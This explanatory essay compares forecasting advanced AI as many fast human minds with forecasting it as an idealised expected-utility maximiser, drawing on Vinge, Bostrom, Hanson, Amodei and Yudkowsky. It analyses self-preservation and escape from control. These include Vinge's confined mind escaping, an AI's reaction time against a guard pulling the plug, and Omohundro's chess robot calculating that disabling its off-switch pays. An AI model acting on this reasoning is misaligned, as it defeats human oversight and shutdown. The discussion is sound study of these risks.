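# Models of advanced AI: accelerated human minds and idealised rational agents

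## What the two models say and where they come from

Nobody has built advanced AI yet, so forecasters usually reason from a stand-in, and two are common. In the fast-human model, a forecaster imagines many copies of human minds, running faster than normal, and asks what they would get done. In the ideal-agent model, the forecaster asks which action would best serve the AI's goals, given what the AI knows, and expects it to take that action. The fast-human model grew out of speculation about running brains on computers, and the ideal-agent model grew out of economics and decision theory.

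Suppose the owners of a company put an AI in charge. What would it do in its first week?

Someone using the fast-human model pictures a good manager with an enormous amount of time. If the AI thinks ten thousand times faster than a person, it gets about 190 years of thought in one week, and copies of it can take over sales, accounts and legal work at once. It reads every contract and email the company ever sent. But it still works roughly as a manager would. It forms a view of the staff, takes some pride in its plan, defends it for longer than it should, and spends much of the week waiting for suppliers to reply.

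A forecaster using the ideal-agent model asks what the AI's goal is (say, the most cash after 500 days) and looks for the action with the best expected result, without picturing a manager. That action might be cutting prices, or selling the company and putting the money in the bank. The forecaster ignores habit and professional custom unless they affect the cash. If the owners seem likely to replace the AI with something worse at making cash, the forecaster expects the AI to take that into account too.

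Some owners have tried a modest version of this. Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit at Andon Market, a store in San Francisco. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also muddled employee schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). It took on two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs (Fortune, 2026). At the company's café in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It then suggested using a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode (Andon Labs, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026).

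*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a more controlled test in which AI agents managed a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Only three of the AI systems tested ever finished with more than $1 million, and all of them did worse than a simple program that follows fixed rules. One, Claude Opus 4.8, explored widely at first but became passive once it had built up a cash reserve.

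An experienced café manager would have checked for a stove before buying eggs, and so would an ideal agent, since checking takes almost no effort. But people who use either model have far more capable systems in mind, so this mistake is only weak evidence against the models.

### Faster minds and better minds

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew the distinction behind much of the later discussion while arguing about whether anyone could keep a superhuman AI safely confined. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asks readers to imagine being locked in their home, with only a thin data link to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find a way to escape. Vinge called this fast-thinking kind of superintelligence "weak superhumanity". The prisoner is an ordinary person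 with a great deal of time, and Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed is tens of thousands of years of its own.

"Strong superhumanity" would take more than running a human mind faster, though Vinge found it hard to say what it would consist of. He doubted that a dog's mind, sped up enough to live through a thousand years, would ever produce a human insight. He thought that many speculations about superintelligence assumed the weak kind without saying so, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

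The dog example illustrates that speeding up a mind doesn't give it an ability it lacks, but it doesn't show that humans lack anything in the way that dogs do. For evidence on that, people on both sides tend to cite the difference between chimpanzees and humans.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the idea more finely in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as that brain would. In a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. When a friend drops a teacup, the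 emulation running at ten thousand times human speed watches it fall for several hours, though a fall from waist height would actually last a little over one hour at that speed. The outside world seems very slow to such a mind, which has to wait a long time for anything it needs from there.

Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, quotes his definition in full. Adding members or organising them better improves such a system. Bostrom had been stricter in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he did not count companies as superintelligences.

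Speeding up one mind can help with tasks where adding more minds helps little. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. A collective does best on work that can be split into parts.

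The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Such a superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Vinge's strong superhumanity fits this category, while his weak superhumanity is a kind of speed superintelligence.

In the fast-human model, advanced AI is like many human minds working at high speed. Software suits this model well. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), explains that one can copy an AI with all its memories, pause it and restart it, and that the copies can pool what they learn. The report also uses a human collective as its threshold for superintelligence, which a system meets if it reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend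 ten years on a single problem.

Bostrom also held that any of his three forms could eventually produce the other two. If he is right, the fast-human model might describe an early period well and then stop applying, because a large population of fast human minds might soon design a better kind of mind.

### The ideal agent

The ideal-agent model starts from how a person ought to choose when the outcome is uncertain. For each action open to it, an ideal agent lists the possible outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. It gives each outcome a probability p, which is how likely it thinks the outcome is if it takes the action, and a utility u, which is how good the outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of the action is the sum

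V = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

and the agent takes the action with the highest V. An agent that always chooses in this way is an expected utility maximiser.

The AI in charge of the company can launch a product today or test it for a month first. It thinks a launch today has a 60% chance of success, which it values at 100, and a 40% chance of a flop, which it values at −50. The expected utility of launching today is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40. A month of testing would raise the chance of success to 80%. By then a rival will have caught up a little, so success would be worth only 80, but a flop would do less damage, at −20. Testing has the higher expected utility, 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × (−20) = 60, so the AI tests first.

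If the rival is quicker and a late success is worth only 50, testing has an expected value of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (−20) = 36, and the AI launches today. The same decision rule now leads to the opposite choice, so a forecaster who uses this model has to assume something about what the AI values and believes to predict what it will do.

Why think that a rational agent has such numbers in the first place? In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started from bare preferences between gambles, and showed that if those preferences meet certain conditions, there are utilities that make the agent's choices come out as maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out the conditions as three axioms, the first of which has two parts, so the usual count is four:

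- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, it likes P at least as much as R.
- Continuity: if Q ranks between P and R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: if it likes P at least as much as Q, it still does when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third gamble R.

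The theorem is about an agent's choices and leaves open how the agent makes them. An agent is coherent if its choices meet these conditions, even if it never multiplies a probability by a utility. People are often incoherent. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised to describe how people treat gains and losses, drops the independence axiom. The standard warning against incoherent preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the trader poorer.

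The most complete version of the ideal is AIXI, a mathematical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI starts by treating every computable world as possible, with simpler worlds more probable. It revises those probabilities as observations come in, and it picks the actions with the highest expected reward across all the worlds that are still possible. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent does better on average across those worlds, although another agent may do better in a particular one. AIXI is impossible to build, because no computer can carry out the full calculation. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory with thermodynamics, which doesn't translate directly into a design for a modern engine. According to the notes in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, Bostrom treats a similar ideal agent as impossible to make but useful as a standard for judging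 imperfect agents.

### Bounded rationality

Every real thinker falls short of that standard. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. *Bounded Rationality* (Doyle, 1997) describes it as "rationality as exhibited by decision makers of limited abilities".

The effort of thinking is a harder problem than missing information, because an ideal agent already allows for what it doesn't know about the world. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considered a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from what the person already knows, so the theory requires them to compute it, even if computing it costs more than the prize. In that case, it is sensible to break the rule. Savage wondered whether one could amend the theory to allow for this cost, and suspected, but could not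 prove, that the attempt would end in paradox.

Griffiths (2019), a cognitive scientist, points out in *Humans* that no realistic organism or machine can always take the action with the highest expected utility, regardless of how hard that action is to find. He prefers a standard he calls resource rationality, which means using the decision method that best balances good results against the computation needed to get them. Some notorious human errors look better by this standard. For example, a swimmer who has time to imagine only a few outcomes does well to dwell on a shark attack, even though this leads to an exaggerated fear of sharks, because a few outcomes picked at their true frequencies would almost always leave the attack out.

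This complicates both models. A faster mind can do more calculation in the same time, so it may get closer to the ideal than any person does. But the best shortcuts depend on which operations are easy or hard for a thinker, and these differ between a brain and a data centre, so there is no particular reason to expect a limited AI to make the same mistakes as a limited human.

### Capability and decision-making

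People arguing over the two models often confuse how capable an AI is with how it decides. An AI's advantage over people might lie in its speed and numbers or in the quality of its thought. Separately, it might act from human-like motives or maximise some objective. *Superintelligence 5* briefly makes a similar distinction between Bostrom's forms, which are ways intelligence can be better, and whether a system pursues goals or merely reacts. The company is an example of how kinds of capability and ways of deciding can combine.

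| | Human-like motives | Maximising |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed and numbers** | Thousands of fast emulations of one able manager run the firm, with that manager's loyalties and blind spots | Thousands of fast copies of a program rank business plans by expected profit, each no cleverer than a good analyst |
| **Quality** | One mind understands markets in ways that no person could, and keeps the firm open because it is fond of the staff | One mind understands markets in ways that no person could, and closes the firm if that scores highest |

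The fast-human model occupies the top left cell and the ideal-agent model the bottom right, but nothing rules out the other two cells. The belief that AI will have thoughts beyond any human is not in itself a reason to believe that it will maximise anything, nor are human-like motives evidence that an AI is merely a fast human. Exact maximising can take unlimited computation, so "maximiser" in the right-hand column means a system that chooses as well as its resources allow.

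A maximiser could have almost any goal. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom defends, as the view that rationality and morality are entirely independent dimensions. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition have argued the opposite, that higher rationality brings a better grasp of what is moral and more ability to act on it. The same article objects that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to treat intelligence as a single quantity on which every agent could be ranked. That objection makes the divisions between the table's rows less clear than they look. Current systems already beat people at many tasks but lack their generality, so one system may belong in different rows for different kinds of work.

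### Training a language model

Where real systems fall in the table depends partly on how developers make them. The leading ones are language models, which developers train in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text, mostly by human writers, and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next, and repeats this over a large part of the internet. Predicting a page well involves learning a good deal about the sort of person who wrote it. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, a forum post, describes the result as a simulator of human-like writers and argues that more capacity and more human text would make the simulation more accurate but not superhuman.

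The second stage is reinforcement learning. The system attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on whether a proof is valid or software runs, a high-scoring method need not resemble anything a person would do.

Supporters of the fast-human model can therefore point to pretraining, and supporters of the ideal-agent model to reinforcement learning, but neither inference is safe. A system that has learned to predict people may work differently from a person, and one that has learned to get high scores may not have high scores as its goal. Genewein and colleagues see pretraining on a massive scale as a limited approximation of the part of AIXI that predicts the world, to which developers would then have to add planning. They consider it an open question how far reinforcement learning already teaches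 language models to plan in that sense.

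## The case for modelling AI as many fast human minds

The fast-human model is literally true of brain emulation, a technology nobody has built yet. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson (2012) lists what engineers would need to emulate a brain: a lot of fast parallel computing, a way to scan the brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, and a good enough model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. You could talk to the resulting mind, which Hanson calls an em, and it might do a job for you if you gave it enough reason to.

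Hanson thinks ordinary economics would still apply to a world of ems. Ems remember being human, and they fall in love, argue and gossip, so what social scientists know about people applies to them too. He also assumes that a firm can copy an em or run it at a different speed, but that nobody knows how to isolate the part that handles music or merge two copies that have diverged. An em therefore joins the economy as a whole worker. The big change is that factories can now make workers, and supply and demand is a good tool for predicting what happens when something becomes cheap to make. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation because economists predict best under those conditions. He offers this as a starting point and doesn't claim that governments will regulate so little.

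The first result is about wages. As Hanson told Gizmodo, competition should push the wage for each type of job down to

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two good ems to compete for the job.

Suppose the hardware for one em costs $1 an hour. A firm spends $2 million training an em as a tax lawyer, then makes 100,000 copies that work 2,000 hours each. Training adds $20 per copy, or one cent an hour. If the firm charges $200 an hour, a rival with its own trained em will undercut it, and the price will end up not far above $1. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the hardware cost once ems copied from around 1,000 different people compete for jobs. Biological humans couldn't live on that. He expects them to live on property and shares, which wouldn't help people who own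 neither.

The second result is faster economic growth. The supply of workers limits growth today, because factories can make machines quickly but not people, and a worker who already has 500 machines gains little from another 500. Once factories can make workers too, that limit goes away. Hanson estimates that the economy would double every few weeks, compared with about every 15 years now. He bases this on the time factories take to reproduce their own mass and on the long-run trend in growth rates. He thinks most of the effect would come from copying ems, and that their speed would add little.

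Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains why the cost of running an em (an emulated human brain) should rise in proportion to its speed. An em that runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but the same amount of memory. The rule fails only for extremely slow ems, for which memory makes up most of the cost. Speed matters more inside organisations. Hanson considers a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. The top three layers contain 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 bosses, who spend most of their time in meetings. The firm could replace them with one em running at 21 times normal speed, for about the same hardware cost. The bosses' meetings with each other would no longer be needed, and the em's subordinates could speed up briefly whenever it wanted to talk to them. However, one mind might not notice as much as 21 different people would.

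The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), objected that Hanson reasons from what people typically do, although firms would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan saw no reason why firms wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who are happy to serve. In that case, he argued, most of Hanson's detail is roughly the opposite of what would happen. Hanson partly allows for this, since he expects ems to be unusually conscientious and agreeable, and to work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. But the more selective firms are, the less the averages of social science describe the people they copy. Caplan's objection weakens the wage argument much less, because that argument depends only on copying and competition.

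Hanson also assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. Instead, language models now do a good deal of professional work, and nobody can emulate a human brain, so the fast-human model is an analogy when applied to existing AI. But Hanson sorted his predictions by the assumptions behind them. Some of the largest, including falling wages and rapid growth, depend only on a machine that can do most jobs and that firms can copy, while those about gossip and love affairs depend on the machine having a human mind.

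### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the analogy its best-known form in 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He has in mind an AI that is probably similar to today's language models, with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
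- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks, and work on it alone, asking for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The chips that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
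- The copies can work separately or together, as people would, and some may have extra training for particular jobs.

Apart from the copies and the speed, Amodei's description roughly fits a brilliant remote employee. He based the speed on the systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Larger models tend to be slower and newer chips faster, and he thought the two effects had roughly cancelled out so far.

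In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei returns to his "country of geniuses" and asks what a national security advisor should worry about if 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, covered the essay for Fortune under a headline that attributed the brainpower of 50 million Nobel laureates to every AI cluster, but in the essay the number is part of a thought experiment. Amodei is also loose about speed, writing in the same sentence that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than humans and that the country takes ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Perhaps the lower figure allows for time the AI spends waiting.

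Amodei doesn't think that such a country could do everything at once. Faster thinking doesn't make cells grow faster, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Even a vastly more powerful computer could predict chaotic systems only a little further ahead. Laws, clinical trials, people's habits and physical limits such as the speed of light would also slow progress. He expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles eventually, for instance by inventing a test on cells that replaces a slower one on animals. For biology, he predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, only about ten times the normal rate, even with millions of minds that each think up to 100 times faster than a person.

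Programmers already run into the first of these limits. Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots*, describes how Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used AI to help track down a fault in a graphics driver. The fix was one line, but finding it took 24 debugging patches and 18 restarts of the system. A faster AI would not have made the restarts any shorter.

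Amodei accepts that a country of geniuses would probably design better AI rather than stay at the level of geniuses for a decade. But he expects this to matter less than people imagine, because the same obstacles would hold back a cleverer system. That is a decent reason to expect drug trials to stay slow, but a weaker reason to keep picturing AI as human geniuses, because, as Bostrom points out, a population of fast minds might soon build a better kind of mind.

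### Trading copies for speed

Copies and speed use the same chips, so whoever owns the chips has to choose between them. Suppose that running one mind at human speed takes a fifth of a chip. With 2 million chips, the owner can run

2,000,000 ÷ 0.2 = 10,000,000 minds at human speed.

If the cost rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes, a mind running at 50 times human speed takes 50 × 0.2 = 10 chips. The owner can then run

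2,000,000 ÷ 10 = 200,000 minds at 50 times human speed.

Either way, the chips produce 10 million days of thought every day. The choice makes no difference for parallel labour, meaning work that many minds can do at the same time. If 10 million contracts each take a day of thought to check, both groups finish in a day, with the slow minds checking one contract each and the fast minds checking 50.

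For serial labour, meaning work that must be done in sequence, speed is much better than extra copies. A proof that takes ten years at human speed, with each step building on the one before, would still take ten years with more copies, but 73 days at 50 times human speed. On these assumptions, the owner should usually prefer fewer, faster minds, unless those minds would spend most of their time waiting.

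Actual prices favour copies much more. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Edwards (2026) reported in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generated 68.2 tokens per second at its standard speed, and about 2.5 times as many in a premium fast mode. The programmer Simon Willison gives the prices for long inputs as $225 per million tokens of output in fast mode and $37.50 in standard mode. Under Hanson's rule, a copy running 2.5 times as fast would cost 2.5 times as much per hour, so each token would cost the same in both modes. Instead, each token costs six times as much in fast mode, so an hour of the fast copy's output costs 2.5 × 6 = 15 times as much, the same as an hour of output from 15 ordinary copies.

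Some of that may be profit, since impatient customers will pay more, but there is also a technical reason. To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's internal numbers from memory, and one fetch can serve many conversations at once. Making each conversation faster generally means sharing each fetch among fewer conversations.

Developers publish speeds much more often than they publish how many instances they are running. A rough calculation at least shows where Amodei's "millions" could come from. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per internal number for each token of text, while generating a token takes about two. If a cluster of chips trains a model on D tokens in T seconds, the same cluster can therefore generate about

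3 × D ÷ T tokens per second,

and the size of the model cancels out. Training on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days gives about 10 million tokens per second. An ordinary typist produces roughly one token per second, so this is enough for 10 million copies writing at typing speed, or 200,000 copies writing 50 times faster. The real numbers would be lower, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train on it.

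### From transistors to minds

Some people expect much bigger speed-ups than 50 or 100 times. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, spent about 12 years explaining the dangers of AI to people, who often asked for a single story of how things might go wrong. When he gave them one, they would think of a way to prevent it and stop worrying, so he began opening with speed instead. He argues that transistors can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells, so digital minds might eventually run 10 million times faster than ours, and we would look to them like plants or rocks. He then shows a slow-motion video of people on a station platform, who barely seem to move, and asks his listener to picture a year going well for humanity while AI systems all over the world live through 10 million years.

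Critch likes this argument because it works the same way whether there is one AI in charge or an economy of them. He tried it on around 30 people, showing half of them the video, and his impression was that those who watched it spent more time coming up with dangers of their own.

The weak point is the step from transistors to minds. The figure of 10 million comes from dividing a chip's clock rate, about a billion ticks per second, by the hundred or so times per second that a neuron can fire. Ege Erdil, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objects that a chip does nothing useful in one tick. On the A100, an Nvidia chip for AI, even the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks to answer, and the next nearest takes 200 to 350. The basic operation in a language model is multiplying two large grids of numbers. The chip needs about 100 microseconds to do this while making good use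 of its hardware. A typical model has around 100 layers with at least two multiplications each, and every layer has to wait for the one before. That gives

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token,

or 50 tokens per second. In those 20 milliseconds the clock ticks 20 million times. A neuron can fire about once every 10 milliseconds, so if a token were the right thing to compare with a neuron firing, the machine would be slower than the brain. That comparison is just as misleading as Critch's, because a single firing isn't a thought either.

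Chips have become much faster since Erdil did this calculation. In August 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) announced that Cerebras chips were running GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's leading models, at up to 750 tokens per second. According to Er, this was 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Fable 5, which would therefore run at nearly 70 tokens per second. Smaller models are faster still. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* reports more than 1,000 tokens per second for a cut-down coding model, and Nakamura reports that Cerebras claims over 4,400 for its newest machine running an open model. Even at 4,400 tokens per second, a clock running at a billion ticks per second ticks more than 200,000 times per token.

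AI systems now write between about 70 and several thousand times faster than a person types. Erdil argues that this doesn't measure how fast they think, because developers can always get more tokens per second by accepting worse ones. GPT-3.5 produced tokens faster than GPT-4, but GPT-4 made more progress on hard problems. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than either. It makes more sense to compare how long a person and an AI take to do the same job equally well, and the result will vary a lot from job to job.

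Heat is a problem too. Erdil uses an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second on 20 watts of power. Nvidia's H100 chip does about as many on 700 watts. If a mind needs that much computation, then running one on such chips at 10 million times human speed would take

700 watts × 10,000,000 = 7 gigawatts,

which is about the output of seven large nuclear reactors, for one mind. At 100 times human speed it would take 70 kilowatts, which is within reach of a single dense rack of servers. Better chips would lower both figures, and so would a more economical way of thinking than the brain's.

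Not everyone who replied to Erdil agreed that the comparison with neurons is worthless. One person calculated that a chip already gives off about 100,000 times as much heat per cubic centimetre as a brain, so the brain's computation could run much faster on a chip if someone worked out how to put it there. An AI chip engineer estimated that a machine with its own circuit for every connection in the network could run at about a million times the brain's speed, though Erdil doubted that signals could cross such a large machine quickly enough. The machine would need over 2,000 times as much hardware as GPT-4 was rumoured to use. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build it, because slower hardware shared by many users earns more money.

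Critch's defenders still have an argument even if AI's speed advantage is far smaller than 10 million times. At 100 times human speed, an AI gets a century of thought every year, and an hour and 40 minutes to think during each minute a person spends writing a reply. The slow-motion video is better evidence for this smaller advantage than for the 10 million figure. If the camera recorded 1,300 frames per second and the video plays at 50, as one viewer worked out, it slows people down by a factor of only 26, and they already look like statues. Another reply to Erdil describes an AI that runs a start-up. It looks up a point of tax law, drafts a job advert, draws up a shortlist of offices and redesigns the product, all 10 to 100 times faster than a human founder, except when it has to wait for someone else.

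At that speed, no person could approve every step the AI takes, though people could still interfere with it. If a guard takes ten seconds to pull the plug, an AI running at 100 times human speed has the equivalent of about 17 minutes to respond. At 10 million times human speed, it has about three years.

### Reasons for preferring the model

People who use the fast-human model like it partly because it is concrete. Few people have any idea what a superintelligence would do in medicine. Amodei instead asks what human biologists would achieve unaided in the next 100 years. A biologist can try to answer that by looking at the last 100. He also asks what ten more discoveries as important as CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, would lead to. The answers may be wrong, but other biologists can dispute them.

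The model also does not assume a new kind of intelligence. Someone who doubts that any mind could have thoughts beyond human understanding can still accept that software is easy to copy, and can check one job at a time whether AI does it as well as a professional. If AI also turns out to surpass people in quality of thought, the model's estimates of what AI can do will be too low, but still useful as a minimum.

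Hanson can also draw on what people already know about organisations, for example that managers become bottlenecks, large groups spend much of their time keeping each other informed, and specialists get more done than generalists. He can then ask which of these facts change when workers are easy to copy. In one of his examples, a single programmer designs the main parts of a large piece of software, then splits into copies that each take one part and split again for the smaller parts. After testing, most of the copies end, until one programmer is left who wrote the whole thing. Each copy remembers making the original plan, so nobody has to explain it to them.

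Critics object that modelling AI as fast human minds also attributes human concepts and motives to it. People who imagine AI as a country of such minds start to wonder about its patriotism, its factions and whether its citizens are bored. An AI may have nothing like these, and may not even divide the world into the same categories as people do. For example, if it considers customers satisfied once they stop complaining, extra speed would only help it stop the complaints sooner.

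Defenders can reply that today's language models learn from human writing, so human concepts are a reasonable first guess for them. They can also leave motives out and use the model only to estimate how much AI could get done. Amodei comes close to this when he admits that the analogy is imperfect, since his geniuses might be anything from completely obedient to "strange and alien in their motivations". He would have the security advisor first ask what the country wants. Leaving motives out seems like a fair answer to the critics, but it limits what the advisor can forecast. The advisor can try to estimate how soon 50 million geniuses with a tenfold advantage in speed could design a new weapon, but can't tell from those numbers whether the country would want one.

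## The case for modelling AI as an ideal rational agent

People who prefer the ideal-agent model think the security advisor can work out a good deal about what the country would want, even without knowing its goals. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. They often start with chess, since many people have lost to a chess program.

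### Predicting a chess engine

Suppose a weak club player plays Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. The player can't predict its moves, because anyone who could do so reliably could play as well as Stockfish. But the player can predict that Stockfish will win, knowing only that it is much better than people at picking moves that lead to a win.

*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. Carlsen could start without a rook and still beat most people. If one of his moves looks bad to you, you look at the board again to see what you missed. You wouldn't do this for someone only moderately better than you, who would win most games but sometimes make blunders that you correctly recognised.

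This way of predicting works whatever goes on inside the player. Stockfish has no feelings about winning, and the club player needn't know how it chooses its moves. *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity* uses "aim" in this sense, saying that an AI aims for a state of the world if its choices and plans tend to bring that state about, as a chess program's tend to bring about checkmate. Yudkowsky also gives the example of a cat, which can catch a mouse from many starting positions. You can predict that the cat will probably catch the mouse without finding any part of its brain that makes plans. Much of its skill may be habit learned from earlier successes and failures.

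A paperclip maximiser is a stock example of an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky has also suggested picturing it as a time machine that always outputs whatever will lead to the most paperclips. People who picture a character tend to give it a character's blind spots, and he hoped that picturing a time machine would avoid this. He accepts that the comparison overstates a superintelligence's abilities in one way, because a time machine could pick winning lottery numbers and a superintelligence could do so only by rigging the draw.

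### Efficiency relative to an observer

*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to set up, turns the chess example into two definitions. Each compares an agent with a particular observer in a particular domain.

- An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. If it estimates a quantity as E and the true value is T, your own best guess of T − E is zero.
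- An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. For every strategy s that you can come up with, the expected utility of what it does is at least the expected utility of s.

An epistemically efficient agent can still be badly wrong. A superintelligence wouldn't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. But you shouldn't expect it to guess 10% too low because it forgot how light hydrogen is, since it can think of that correction if you can.

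Instrumental efficiency lets a forecaster set a minimum on how well an AI will do on average. Suppose the AI in charge of the company is instrumentally efficient relative to the owners, and its goal is to have the most cash after 500 days. The owners notice that they could sell the company for $3 million. They can then predict that the AI will end up with at least $3 million on average, though not that it will sell. If someone forecasts that it will cut prices and finish with $2 million, either the AI won't cut prices, or cutting prices would bring in more than $2 million, or the sale has a flaw that the owners missed.

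The stock market is the closest thing to this in ordinary life. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he loves Super Mario, but the people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too. If they hadn't, the first hedge fund to find out would have bought shares until the price went up, before the uncle got there. When economists call such a market efficient, they mean that you probably can't tell whether a price is too high or too low, even though it may be wrong. There are exceptions, and some friends of Yudkowsky and Soares made good money by predicting how COVID lockdowns would affect share prices.

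The comparison with a stock market covers only estimates, because a market doesn't choose between plans. Companies do, and they are often visibly bad at it. Arbital gives the example of a share price that jumps when a company fires its chief executive, after years in which investors could see the mistakes but couldn't profit from correcting them. No person or organisation is instrumentally efficient relative to everyone else across the whole real world. The known examples are narrow, such as a perfect tic-tac-toe player, or a chess engine relative to an amateur.

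One reader of the Arbital entry offered a short proof that a superintelligence would make no errors that people could predict. The proof assumes that a superintelligence corrects any bias it knows about, and that it predicts its own remaining errors better than people can. It would then already have predicted and corrected any error that a person could predict. The proof is valid, but its second assumption is very close to its conclusion. An AI could be better than people at nearly everything and still be worse than an outsider at noticing one type of mistake.

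Another reader objected that hardly any argument about superintelligence needs efficiency. An AI that is smarter than people in some ways could already be dangerous or valuable, and nothing special happens when it becomes smarter in every way. A defender of the concept agreed that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do. The concept is still useful for answering forecasts in which a brilliant AI overlooks obvious options. In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, for example, an AI tries to wipe out humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o, a chatbot of the time, whether Ultron had any better options, and it promptly listed many.

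### From playing chess to staying switched on

The forecaster still needs to know what an AI would do with its abilities. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the early case for it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) starts with a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess if it is turned off, so it should try to stay on. Some people at his early lectures angrily disputed this argument.

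Suppose the robot values each good game equally and expects to play 10 a day for the next 1,000 days, or 10,000 in all. There is a 5% chance that its owner will switch it off for good tomorrow morning. If it does nothing, it can expect

0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500 games.

If it spends tomorrow disabling the switch instead, it loses one day's play but removes the risk, which leaves

10,000 − 10 = 9,990 games.

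An expected utility maximiser disables the switch, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. The same reasoning produces the rest of what Omohundro called the basic AI drives. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, named efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, also argued that an AI would study its own workings, improve itself, state its goals more precisely and act more like a rational economic agent. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* includes keeping its goals unchanged. For the chess robot, the main ones come out like this:

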